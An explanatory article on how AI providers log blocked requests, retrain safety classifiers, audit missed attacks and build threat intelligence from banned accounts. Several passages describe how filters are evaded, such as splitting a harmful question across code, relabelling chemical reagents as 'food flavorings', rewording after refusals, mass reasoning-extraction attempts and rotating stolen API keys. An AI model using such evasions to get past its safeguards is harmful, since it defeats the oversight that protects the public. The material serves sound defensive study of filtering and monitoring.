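# Logs of blocked AI requests: learning about attackers, retraining filters, and the cost to privacy

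## What a blocked-request log contains and how it feeds back into the filter

Services such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT block some of the requests they receive. They run filters alongside the AI model. These automatic classifiers score requests and answers for signs of harm and can stop them. The model is also trained to refuse some requests itself. A blocked-request log stores the requests that a filter or the model stopped, with their scores, times, accounts and the action taken. Investigators read the log to learn who is trying to misuse the service and how, and engineers use it to retrain the filters.

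Email and banking used this arrangement before AI services did. Mail providers retrained spam filters on the messages that users marked as junk, and spammers reworded their messages to get through. Card issuers did much the same with payments, and they had the advantage that cardholders eventually report fraudulent charges by disputing them. An AI service seldom gets this kind of confirmation, because someone who is refused malware does not report what they wanted it for.

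The quality of these filters now affects when companies release models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on November 30, 2026 that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

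### Where a request can stop

Anthropic's first generation of Constitutional Classifiers had one filter on the input and another on the output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company trained them. Staff write a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, a model writes many example prompts and answers from that list, and the filters learn from the examples. Anthropic tested the filters on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. The filters reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and increased the computation needed by 23.7%.

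Two filters that each check only half of a conversation can miss some attacks, though. Testers split a harmful question across a computer program and had the model reassemble it, or told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" so that the answer looked innocent when read alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single filter that scores the prompt, then keeps scoring the answer in light of the prompt as the model writes. A block can therefore come partway through an answer, leaving a fragment of output to store along with the prompt.

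According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, software developers who connect to Claude get a machine-readable refusal marker when a filter blocks them, but the model's own refusals arrive as ordinary text. A log that collected only the markers would miss the model's refusals, and somebody would have to search the answers to find them.

Often a weaker model answers the user instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the example of penetration testing, which means authorised attempts to break into a system. If such a request to Claude Opus 5 is flagged, it may go to the older Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. A milder step is to add extra instructions for the model to the request, which Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls response steering.

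Users have not always been able to see such interventions. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic released the model with a covert limit on requests for help with AI research, then withdrew the limit after protests. Flagged requests of that kind now visibly switch to another model, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Visibility also matters for the log, because users cannot report a wrong block they never noticed.

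The most severe measure is banning the account, usually after a pattern of violations. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals. The small number of reversals is weak evidence that the bans were right, since there was only about one appeal for every twenty bans.

### When a flag means "check again"

A flag is the mark that a filter puts on a request, and it need not lead to a block. The exchange filter worked better than the older pair but cost half as much again to run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a very cheap check in front of it: a linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum over numbers that the protected model computes anyway as it reads and writes. The probe scores all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate small language model for a closer look, and the system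 combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For an exchange that the probe has escalated, it is this combined score that determines whether the system refuses.

The team tested the design on a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting December 1, 2025, in a shadow deployment, where a new filter scores real requests but its verdicts don't take effect. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. Per million queries, that is 55,000 flags and 500 queries marked for refusal, so an analyst who treated every flag as attempted misuse would count 110 attempts for each query the system would have refused. In OpenAI's two-tier filter, which Cunningham and colleagues describe for comparison, the first tier checks only whether the content concerns biology, so a flag at that stage does not mean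 the content was judged harmful.

The paper compares four versions of the system. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Added computation (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
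| Exchange filter | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last version uses by far the least computation, and its testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. It also refuses slightly more queries than the two versions above it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports roughly 1% extra computation and an 87% drop in refusals from the original 2025 system's rate of 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured against the paper's rebuilt version of the older filters, which refused 0.073%. The summary also describes the new rate of 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper counts all queries. Some of those 500 refusals per million queries were presumably real attempts to get dangerous help, and nobody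 can tell how many without further review.

### The fields of a record

The reply a developer receives after a block gives some idea of what the service records. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a reply with an identifier, the model's name, the fact of refusal, a category, a one-line explanation and a count of the text processed. The five categories are cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and a general one for everything else. The reply contains no score or threshold. An attacker could use those to adjust a prompt until it passed the filter, but engineers need both to study the filter's mistakes.

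The record below is invented. It draws on Anthropic's warning to users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that commit hashes can trigger a filter because they look like a cipher. Commit hashes are the long strings of letters and digits that label versions of a program.

| Field | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Time | November 12, 2026, 09:14 UTC |
| Account | acct-4417 |
| Model version | example-model-3 |
| Filter version | bio-filter-12 |
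| Text | "Which of these 40 commits broke the labels in our yeast inventory app?", followed by the hashes |
| Category | Biology |
| Score | 0.71 |
| Threshold | 0.65 |
| Action | Sent to a weaker model |
| Reviewer's label | Empty |

The request is harmless, but it mentions yeast, contains what looks like code, and scored slightly above the blocking threshold. A reader can't tell from the record that the block was a mistake until a reviewer fills in the last field.

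Anthropic's filters on Opus 5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so the user may never have typed the passage that caused a block. If the log stores all of this together in one text field, reviewers could wrongly attribute a stranger's web page to the account holder.

The number of records can also differ from the number of attempts. If a developer's program continues a conversation without removing the blocked message, the refusals continue, and a single message can produce several records. Attempts can be undercounted when developers turn on automatic switching, because for about an hour after a block, the service can send later turns of the same conversation straight to the weaker model, with no new refusal to log.

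### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The threshold is the score at which the filter acts. Wherever engineers set it, the filter will make some mistakes, and these come in two kinds. Suppose that 100,000 requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 90 | 100 |
| Filter lets through | 10 | 99,800 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter wrongly flags, here 100 out of 99,900, or about 0.1%. The miss rate, which many papers call the false negative rate, is the share of harmful requests that get through, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. If the service blocks whatever the filter flags, the blocked-request log contains only the requests in the upper row, which is one reason it is a biased sample of what people send.

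A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Engineers often decide what rate of false positives they can tolerate and set the threshold to match. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, tuned several of their filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A company may also choose to err heavily on the side of blocking. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

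Fable 5 launched with a filter that stopped almost all questions about biology. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution to spell out harmless uses, produced new training data from it and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Unlike moving a threshold, retraining of this kind can reduce one type of error without a matching rise in the other. Anthropic checked that the new filter would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it is harder to judge whether misses rose because the announcement gives no figure for them.

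The episode also shows why a record needs to include the filter's version. A biology block from July 2026 might mean only that someone asked about a blood test, while the same entry from a newer version a month later would be better evidence of something risky.

Error rates also differ by subject. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges developers for certain refusals in biology, AI development and the extraction of reasoning, where it measures few false positives. It does this to make mass attempts to evade the filter more expensive. It does not charge for the equivalent refusals in cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing.

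### From the log to the next filter

Suppose the provider stores the yeast record for as long as its retention rules allow. A reviewer or another model then reads the text and labels the block as right or wrong. The developer can speed this up by complaining about the block, and Anthropic says that reports of incorrect blocks help it narrow its safeguards.

Investigators would have little use for one harmless question about an inventory app. They would look more closely at an account that triggered the filter repeatedly, a kind of monitoring Anthropic proposed when it introduced its classifiers in 2025. The company's investigators also use outside tips and public sources. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they establish what the person was doing and how, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, and use the findings to change the filters.

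The same record is useful for training because the filter got it wrong. Engineers can add it, with its corrected label, to the next filter's training data. Constitutional Classifiers also allow the log to be used less directly. Staff who notice a run of blocked commit hashes can rewrite the rules and have a model generate new examples, so the log shapes the filter through what staff conclude from it and no customer's text has to enter the training set. This protects privacy to some degree, but machine-written examples may not resemble what customers send, and Cunningham and colleagues list data closer to live traffic as a possible improvement.

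Retraining can also start with an outside report, since an attack that gets past the filter does not appear in the log of blocked requests. In the summer of 2026, Amazon reported a technique that got past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic trained a new filter against it, which stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but produced more false positives on routine coding and debugging, the Miami Herald reported.

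Once the new filter is running, an attacker whose prompt worked last week but is now refused may reword it, give up or try another company's model. Harmless users also adjust, learning to leave out the hashes. The new filter therefore receives somewhat different requests from the ones engineers trained it on, and the requests it blocks are logged for the next round of training.

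## Why the log misrepresents both attackers and users

The log is an inaccurate record of misuse because it contains many requests from people who meant no harm and leaves out the attacks that got past the filter.

### How many of the records are harmless

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 1,000 of them are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000. If the service blocks everything the filter flags, the log holds 950 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. Now suppose that only 100 of the million are harmful and the filter works exactly as well as before:

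| | 1,000 harmful requests | 100 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in the log | 950 | 95 |
| Harmless requests in the log | 999 | 1,000 |
| Harmful share of the log | 49% | 9% |
| Harmful requests that got through | 50 | 5 |

Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even if the filter wrongly blocks only a tiny share of them, they make up much of the log. Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often users see posts that break its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views go to such posts and the automatic labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the views it marks are mistakes.

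An analyst who knows the filter's error rates can work backwards from the size of the log. Let h be the harmful share of all requests, r the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f the false positive rate. Then:

flagged share = r × h + f × (1 − h)

h = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

In the first example the filter flags 1,949 requests in a million, and the formula gives (0.001949 − 0.001) / (0.95 − 0.001) = 0.001, or 1,000 harmful requests, which is correct. The result is very sensitive to the false positive rate, f. If the true rate were 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the formula would give only about 470 harmful requests for the same log.

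Engineers can easily get f wrong, because a filter may wrongly flag a larger share of real prompts than of test prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several jailbreak detectors so that each would wrongly flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, one detector wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which model it protected. These were research detectors on small open models, so a commercial filter tuned on live traffic may do much better. But if the filter in the first example had a false positive rate of 0.3% in practice, only 24% of the requests in its log would be harmful.

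The log includes some harmless requests by design. The safety margin on Fable 5's cybersecurity filter covers a large fraction of what Anthropic calls low-risk dual-use requests, such as research on the dark web or looking for software flaws that other tools can already find. The filter is meant to block these requests, but an analyst counting attackers should leave them out.

The number of records depends on company policy as well as on what people ask. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) makes this point about social media, where a rise in deleted hate speech could mean more hate speech, more moderation or a new rule. After Anthropic narrowed its biology filter in August 2026, someone counting only blocks might have concluded that interest in dangerous biology had collapsed.

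### Labels can be wrong too

Reviewers can't always label records reliably enough to separate the harmful from the harmless. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a filter model, lists some easy-to-spot mistakes, in which the model flagged harmless prompts because they used phrases such as "burn it down" figuratively. A notable portion of the apparent false positives are harder to judge, because the benchmark had labelled the prompts safe but they discussed things like covert poisoning or a planned theft. The paper counts these as errors in the benchmark, which is convenient for the filter's developers but seems fair for the examples it describes.

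Using a model as the reviewer brings back the base-rate problem. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared an automatic grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions about models' answers. Humans had marked 146 as harmful. The grader marked 303, of which 70 (23%) were correct. It missed the other 76 harmful cases, mostly because the harmful material was framed as education or explanation.

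Public collections of jailbreaks have errors in both directions. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Huang and colleagues took 2,674 prompts that an existing collection had marked as jailbreaks and confirmed only 900 as the general-purpose kind they wanted. Many of the rest were sexual role-play stories or tricks for one particular request, so they were not all innocent. They also found 54 jailbreaks in WildChat conversations meant to serve as harmless examples. They checked by hand only the 1,200 prompts that drew a toxic answer from a model, so they may have missed others.

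If engineers in the first example treat every block as a confirmed attack when they retrain the filter, they teach it that 999 harmless requests are harmful.

### The attacks that are missing

The 50 harmful requests that got through in the first example do not appear in the blocked-request log. Statisticians have studied a similar problem, called "selective labels", in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to a 2017 paper on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. The court eventually learns whether a released defendant commits another crime, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

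Fraud detection has the same problem. A payment company finds out which of the payments it allowed were fraudulent, but it never learns whether a payment it blocked was. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) gives the example of a bank that refuses to open an account and so can never confirm that the applicant was a fraudster.

The operator of a chat filter has the reverse problem, because its staff mostly examine blocked requests and leave the far larger number that passed unread. Insurance is a closer parallel than payments, because an insurer can establish fraud only by investigating a claim. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that an insurer that uses its existing predictions to choose which claims to investigate may never learn to recognise other kinds of fraud. The paper proposes choosing partly at random, so that even the least suspicious claims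 have some chance of being investigated.

The chat operator has one advantage over the payment company. A blocked payment never has an outcome to check, but someone could read the requests that passed and the model's answers for as long as the provider keeps them. The harmful ones are hard to find, though. In the first example, 998,051 requests passed and 50 of them were harmful, so a random audit of 10,000 passed requests would find about 0.5 harmful requests on average, and roughly six in ten such audits would find none.

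The operator would learn little from finding no missed attacks. When n random checks find nothing, a rule of thumb puts the true rate probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Here that means up to about 300 missed attacks, and a filter that blocked 950 attacks and missed 300 would have a miss rate of 24% instead of 5%.

Wei and colleagues distinguish between precision, the share of flagged items that really are bad, and recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate. Reviewers can easily estimate precision by labeling a random sample of the log, but recall is harder to estimate because misses are rare. If one passed item in 1,000 is bad, reviewers need to label about 96,000 random items to estimate that rate to within 20%. At one in 20,000, as in the example here, they would need 1.9 million labels by the same formula, which is more than the number of requests that passed.

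High accuracy can hide how much a filter misses. Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter for a collection of 1.7 million comments on news sites. It was right nearly 95% of the time but caught only a third of the toxic comments.

### Auditing what the filter let through

An audit is more efficient if it concentrates on requests that scored just below the threshold, because the attacks a filter misses often score in that range. Tehabsim and colleagues found an extreme case in which a detector protecting Llama 2 caught 11% of one family of attacks at one threshold and all of them at a slightly lower one. Lowering the threshold raised false positives from 5.4% to 7.6%.

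Suppose that 40 of the 50 missed attacks are among the 10,000 passed requests with the highest scores. Reviewers read 5,000 requests from that band and 5,000 from everything below it:

| | Just below the threshold | All lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that passed | 10,000 | 988,051 |
| Missed attacks among them | 40 | 10 |
| Requests audited | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 2 | about 1 in 198 |
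| Weight of each record | 2 | about 198 |
| Attacks found, on average | 20 | 0.05 |
| Weighted estimate, on average | 40 | 10 |

This audit covers as many requests as the random one but finds about 20 attacks instead of an average of 0.5. To correct for the deliberate bias in selection, each record is weighted by 1 divided by its chance of being selected, so a request with a one-in-two chance counts as two. Without weights, 20 attacks in 10,000 audited requests would give a rate 40 times too high.

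The estimate is right on average but varies widely from one audit to the next. About 19 audits in 20 would find no attacks among the lower-scoring requests, giving an estimated total near 40. The remaining one would find an attack there, which would be counted 198 times, raising the estimate to roughly 240.

Pinterest uses a smoother version of this method. Each post's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and on its risk score, and a small constant keeps that chance above zero. Over a year of daily use, this produced samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Gains can be much smaller, though. When Wei and colleagues grouped Reddit comments by score before sampling, they needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than with random sampling.

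The constant matters because weighting can only scale up requests that reviewers have some chance of seeing, so it can't recover attacks among low-scoring requests if the operator never audits them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels, even when the data contain every factor that influenced the decision.

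Weighting also magnifies reviewers' mistakes. If a model reviews the 5,000 low-scoring requests and wrongly marks 0.1% of them as attacks, the weights turn those five false detections into almost 1,000. Dobi and colleagues therefore send the detections that most affect the estimate to human experts before accepting a rise as real.

Audits go out of date as well. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that past audits cannot guarantee a current error rate unless the operator assumes a limit on how fast it can change. The proposed method adds an allowance for the age of the evidence. With a maximum error rate of 1% and an assumed worsening of up to 0.1 percentage points a week, four-week-old audits would have to show an error rate below 0.6%. Nobody can work out the right allowance from the filter's scores, so someone has to choose it in advance.

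A second, different detector can search for what the first one missed without a reviewer reading everything. Slingshot AI tried this on Ash, its mental health chatbot, whose safety classifier looks for signs of suicide risk and self-harm. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 20,000 randomly chosen conversations. Clinicians read the conversations that only the model had flagged and confirmed that the classifier had missed 80. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them anyway.

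The team, several of whom work for Slingshot, then checked the judge. Clinicians who didn't know its verdicts read 600 random conversations and found six that involved suicide or self-harm. The judge had caught all six, but with so few cases, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 100%.

Attackers would make this kind of check harder because they disguise what they want, and a disguise that fools one detector may fool another. A second detector that works on a different principle helps. Piet and colleagues built one, Active Monitoring, that tests what a suspicious prompt makes a model do. It found some attacks that their trained classifier missed.

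User reports cost less, but they cover wrong blocks better than missed attacks, because someone who has just obtained forbidden help has no reason to report it. Dobi and colleagues note that people who look for rule-breaking content are similarly reluctant to report it, and they found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and what users saw. Reports of successful attacks come mainly from researchers and other companies. Anthropic accepts reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. These reports can reveal methods that no audit would have found, but they don't show how many attackers use them.

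### Letting some suspected fraud happen

Payment companies can fill the gap in their own data by allowing a few payments that they would normally block. Manapat explained how the payment company Stripe came to do this in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. Stripe retrained a fraud model after a year, and the new version performed much worse than the original. Fraudsters had changed their behaviour somewhat, but Manapat attributed most of the decline to the old model, which had blocked the payments the new one needed to learn from.

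Stripe's simplest remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat illustrated the calculation with invented numbers:

1. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above the blocking threshold, and the company lets 5,000 of them through.
2. Of those 5,000, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each stands for 20 payments, so the estimate is 80,000 frauds above the threshold.
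3. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold and went through as usual.
4. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

The company can also use the weight of 20 when it trains the next model. In a refined version, it lets through more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and hardly any at the highest scores. This makes the cost easier to control, and Manapat imagined a risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for it. But the estimate can again become unstable, because a single payment with a 1-in-10,000 chance of going through gets a weight of 10,000.

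Payment companies have continued to work on such estimates. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) compares ways of using records of past decisions to estimate how a different decision rule would have performed.

The method is acceptable in payments because the company knows roughly how much each mistake will cost and can refund the victim. An AI provider cannot take back instructions for making a pathogen, and Anthropic considers misuse of Fable 5 in biology potentially catastrophic. In the first example, letting through 5% of blocked requests would mean answering about 48 harmful ones, nearly doubling the 50 that already get past the filter.

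Attackers could also exploit the lottery by repeating a request. If each blocked request had an independent 5% chance of going through, someone who sent the same one 14 times would have a better than even chance of an answer. Manapat raised the problem of repeated attempts with stolen cards, and his solution was to allow or block a whole checkout session together. An AI provider could make one random choice per account, but attackers can open more accounts.

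For the most dangerous categories, a provider can learn some of the same things by running a sample of blocked requests internally and grading what the model would have written, without sending anyone an answer. Letting a random sample of blocked requests through is easier to defend where a single answer can do little damage, and in those categories the provider would also see what users did next.

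### What a blocked attempt says about ability

Even a correctly labelled attack shows only what someone asked for. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested 6,000 prompts on seven models. Of these prompts, 53% were labelled malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful answer from at least one model, and 18 drew one from all seven.

A harmful answer may still be of little use to the person who gets it. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and only three met their stricter test of containing something a person could act on.

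Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in 2026, rates a technique by how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever the request was. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw at that time would have rated as severe, but one that does so today rates zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

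A record of a blocked request contains too little information to judge the person who sent it. The score measures how closely the text resembles forbidden content, so a teenager who bluntly asks for nerve gas may score higher than a chemist who splits the same question into innocent-looking parts. The log also overrepresents failed attempts. If someone rewords a prompt after each of nine refusals and succeeds on the tenth attempt, the log contains the nine failures, while the successful request is stored, if at all, with the ordinary traffic.

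## Turning logged requests into threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is organised knowledge of who attackers are, what they want and how they work. One blocked request reveals little about its sender, so investigators look at what the person did next. Suppose two people each ask a chatbot for malware and the filter blocks both. The first person then asks for help with a cover letter. The second sends the request again a minute later with one phrase changed, then presents it as a class exercise, then splits it into two innocent-looking halves. The later requests suggest that only the second person was determined to get an answer.

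### Reading requests in sequence

Investigators can start by grouping requests for the same thing. Software can do this by turning each request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then grouping the requests whose lists are close together. This can find rewordings that a search for identical text would miss.

A large group of nearly identical requests suggests that someone is testing the filter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique to make the model reveal its private reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign to copy Claude's abilities. So many requests with the same goal were plainly an experiment, though any one of them could have come from a user curious about how the model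 thinks.

Counting blocks can mislead, though, because a filter tends to repeat its mistakes. The developer of the yeast inventory app would trigger it every time she pasted in her commit hashes, and could collect five blocks in a morning. Those five blocks would look like strong evidence of misuse to an analyst who assumed that mistakes were independent. Under that assumption, if the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, a harmless user who sends 200 requests a month has about a 1 in 440,000 chance of being blocked five or more times in that month.

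The changes a person makes between attempts are more informative than the number of attempts. Someone who keeps the same goal and changes only how they disguise it is probably trying to get past the filter. But a harmless user may also rephrase a question several times after the filter wrongly blocks it, so investigators need other evidence.

### Linking accounts

Attackers often spread their requests over many accounts, so investigators look for details the accounts share, such as network addresses, payment cards, sign-up dates or identical passages of text. Proxy accounts pass on requests for hidden customers, and Anthropic tries to trace groups of them to a single organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

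One of its cases began in May 2026, when the company's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, which means altering the virus to give it new or stronger properties. It suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The filter had blocked all the related exchanges, but the combination of subject and institution still worried Anthropic enough to investigate further.

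The investigators found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that let dozens of life-science researchers use AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform used zero data retention, a contract term that bars the provider from storing prompts or answers after processing, which hid what its customers asked. But its developers also used Claude for their own programming, through resellers and fake accounts that the term did not cover. In those accounts, they described the researchers as customers who were sensitive to being blocked, and they built a feature that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic seems to have learned what the platform was for largely from these developer accounts.

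Anthropic banned the linked accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told governments and the other AI labs affected. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and its customers were still reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. Outsiders can't check much of this account because Anthropic did not name the institutions or the countries.

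Links between accounts can also point to the wrong person. The same report describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a model. The hacktivist rotated the keys to mix the requests with those of the keys' owners. An analyst who relied on the keys alone would have attributed the campaign to those owners.

### Curiosity or a campaign

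Anthropic argues that openly malicious biology requests often come from unsophisticated actors, because more capable ones make each request look like ordinary research. The company searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence work, called the problem "an incredibly nuanced situation" (The Next Web, *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026) and said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

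Sometimes the same person's later requests show whether a refused plan went ahead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked in October 2025 for help planning an operation to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused and the user stopped. At the end of the month, the user asked the model to polish a status report on the operation, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

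OpenAI could have learned from the refused request only that someone had a plan. The status report also named a hashtag that investigators could check, and they found it posted with memes attacking Takaichi on several websites from late October onwards. The campaign had little effect, and by late November no video on one YouTube channel that used the hashtag had more than four views. Still, ChatGPT's refusal to help had not stopped the operation.

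Other campaigns may never trigger a refusal. Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played over 4,700 invented characters and talked to at least 25,000 real people. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and nobody could have told from a single conversation that the apps advertised the characters as human and charged users to talk to them.

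### Naming the methods

Once investigators know what an account was doing, they need to describe it in terms other teams can use. For cyberattacks they often use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The catalogue has 14 tactics, which are the goals an attacker has at different stages, such as getting into a network or stealing data. Under each tactic it lists numbered techniques for reaching the goal, such as phishing (T1566).

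AI companies use ATT&CK to plan their defences as well as to describe past attacks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists ATT&CK among the frameworks that developers often use to set out the steps an attacker would have to take.

### A year of banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) is the largest public attempt to describe misuse of one AI service in terms of ATT&CK. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The team summarized what each account had done, extracted the methods from each summary and matched them to ATT&CK.

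This gave 13,873 observed actions covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Accounts averaged about 17 actions each, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so an "action" seems to mean one technique used by one account, however many requests it took.

Most people wanted help preparing an attack. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to write malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code to evade security software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

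The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components:

| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the person's intent was, how skilled they were, what other intelligence showed about them and how they avoided detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the harm, and how easily the interface allowed automatic action |
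| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences, judged by filters and investigators |

Traditional risk formulas multiply components such as threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added the scores instead, to catch cases where one component was absent or unknown. Suppose someone openly wants to do harm and gets working malware from the model, but investigators know of no victim. With invented scores of 28 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, the account gets 58 points by addition and none by multiplication. The drawback is that a high score shows only how much the case should worry defenders, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

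The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. People also used Claude somewhat more for work inside networks they had already entered. Listing the user accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. No other technique was as good a marker of high risk. The number of techniques an account used was a poor marker. Its correlation with the score was 0.27, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation. The number of techniques also differed little by skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

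The number of techniques an actor uses is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. The most dangerous actor in the study, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, had the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk ones. Anthropic had exposed its espionage campaign in November 2025. GTG-1002 stood out because of the software it had built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This software let the model scan networks, break into systems and decide what to try next, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions.

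ATT&CK has ID numbers for individual steps but none for using an AI system to link and carry out those steps. Someone who asks for advice on 30 steps, one at a time, could therefore have the same list of techniques as someone whose software performs all 30.

In response, Anthropic expanded its classifiers and probes to catch the techniques associated with high scores, and began developing ways to detect long automated sequences that don't fit any ATT&CK entry. On its most capable models, it now blocks requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive. Requests that could serve either attackers or defenders go through a programme for verified security professionals. The study gives no error rates for the changed filters, so readers can't tell how many more attacks they catch or how many more harmless requests they block.

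### How far the findings hold

The percentages cover only a subset of the accounts Anthropic investigated and banned, because Guru and colleagues chose those that had left enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. Someone who asked for one piece of malware and left would be less likely to qualify than someone who worked with Claude for weeks. The median of 16 techniques may therefore be too high for banned accounts in general. The sample also excludes attackers whom Anthropic never caught.

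The study also describes banned accounts rather than blocked requests, so its results can't show what share of harmful requests the filters stopped or what a typical blocked request looks like. Many of the account holders got help from Claude before losing access, and GTG-1002 used it to break into real organisations. Investigators could see what people did with that help, which is an advantage over the blocked-request log for learning how attackers work.

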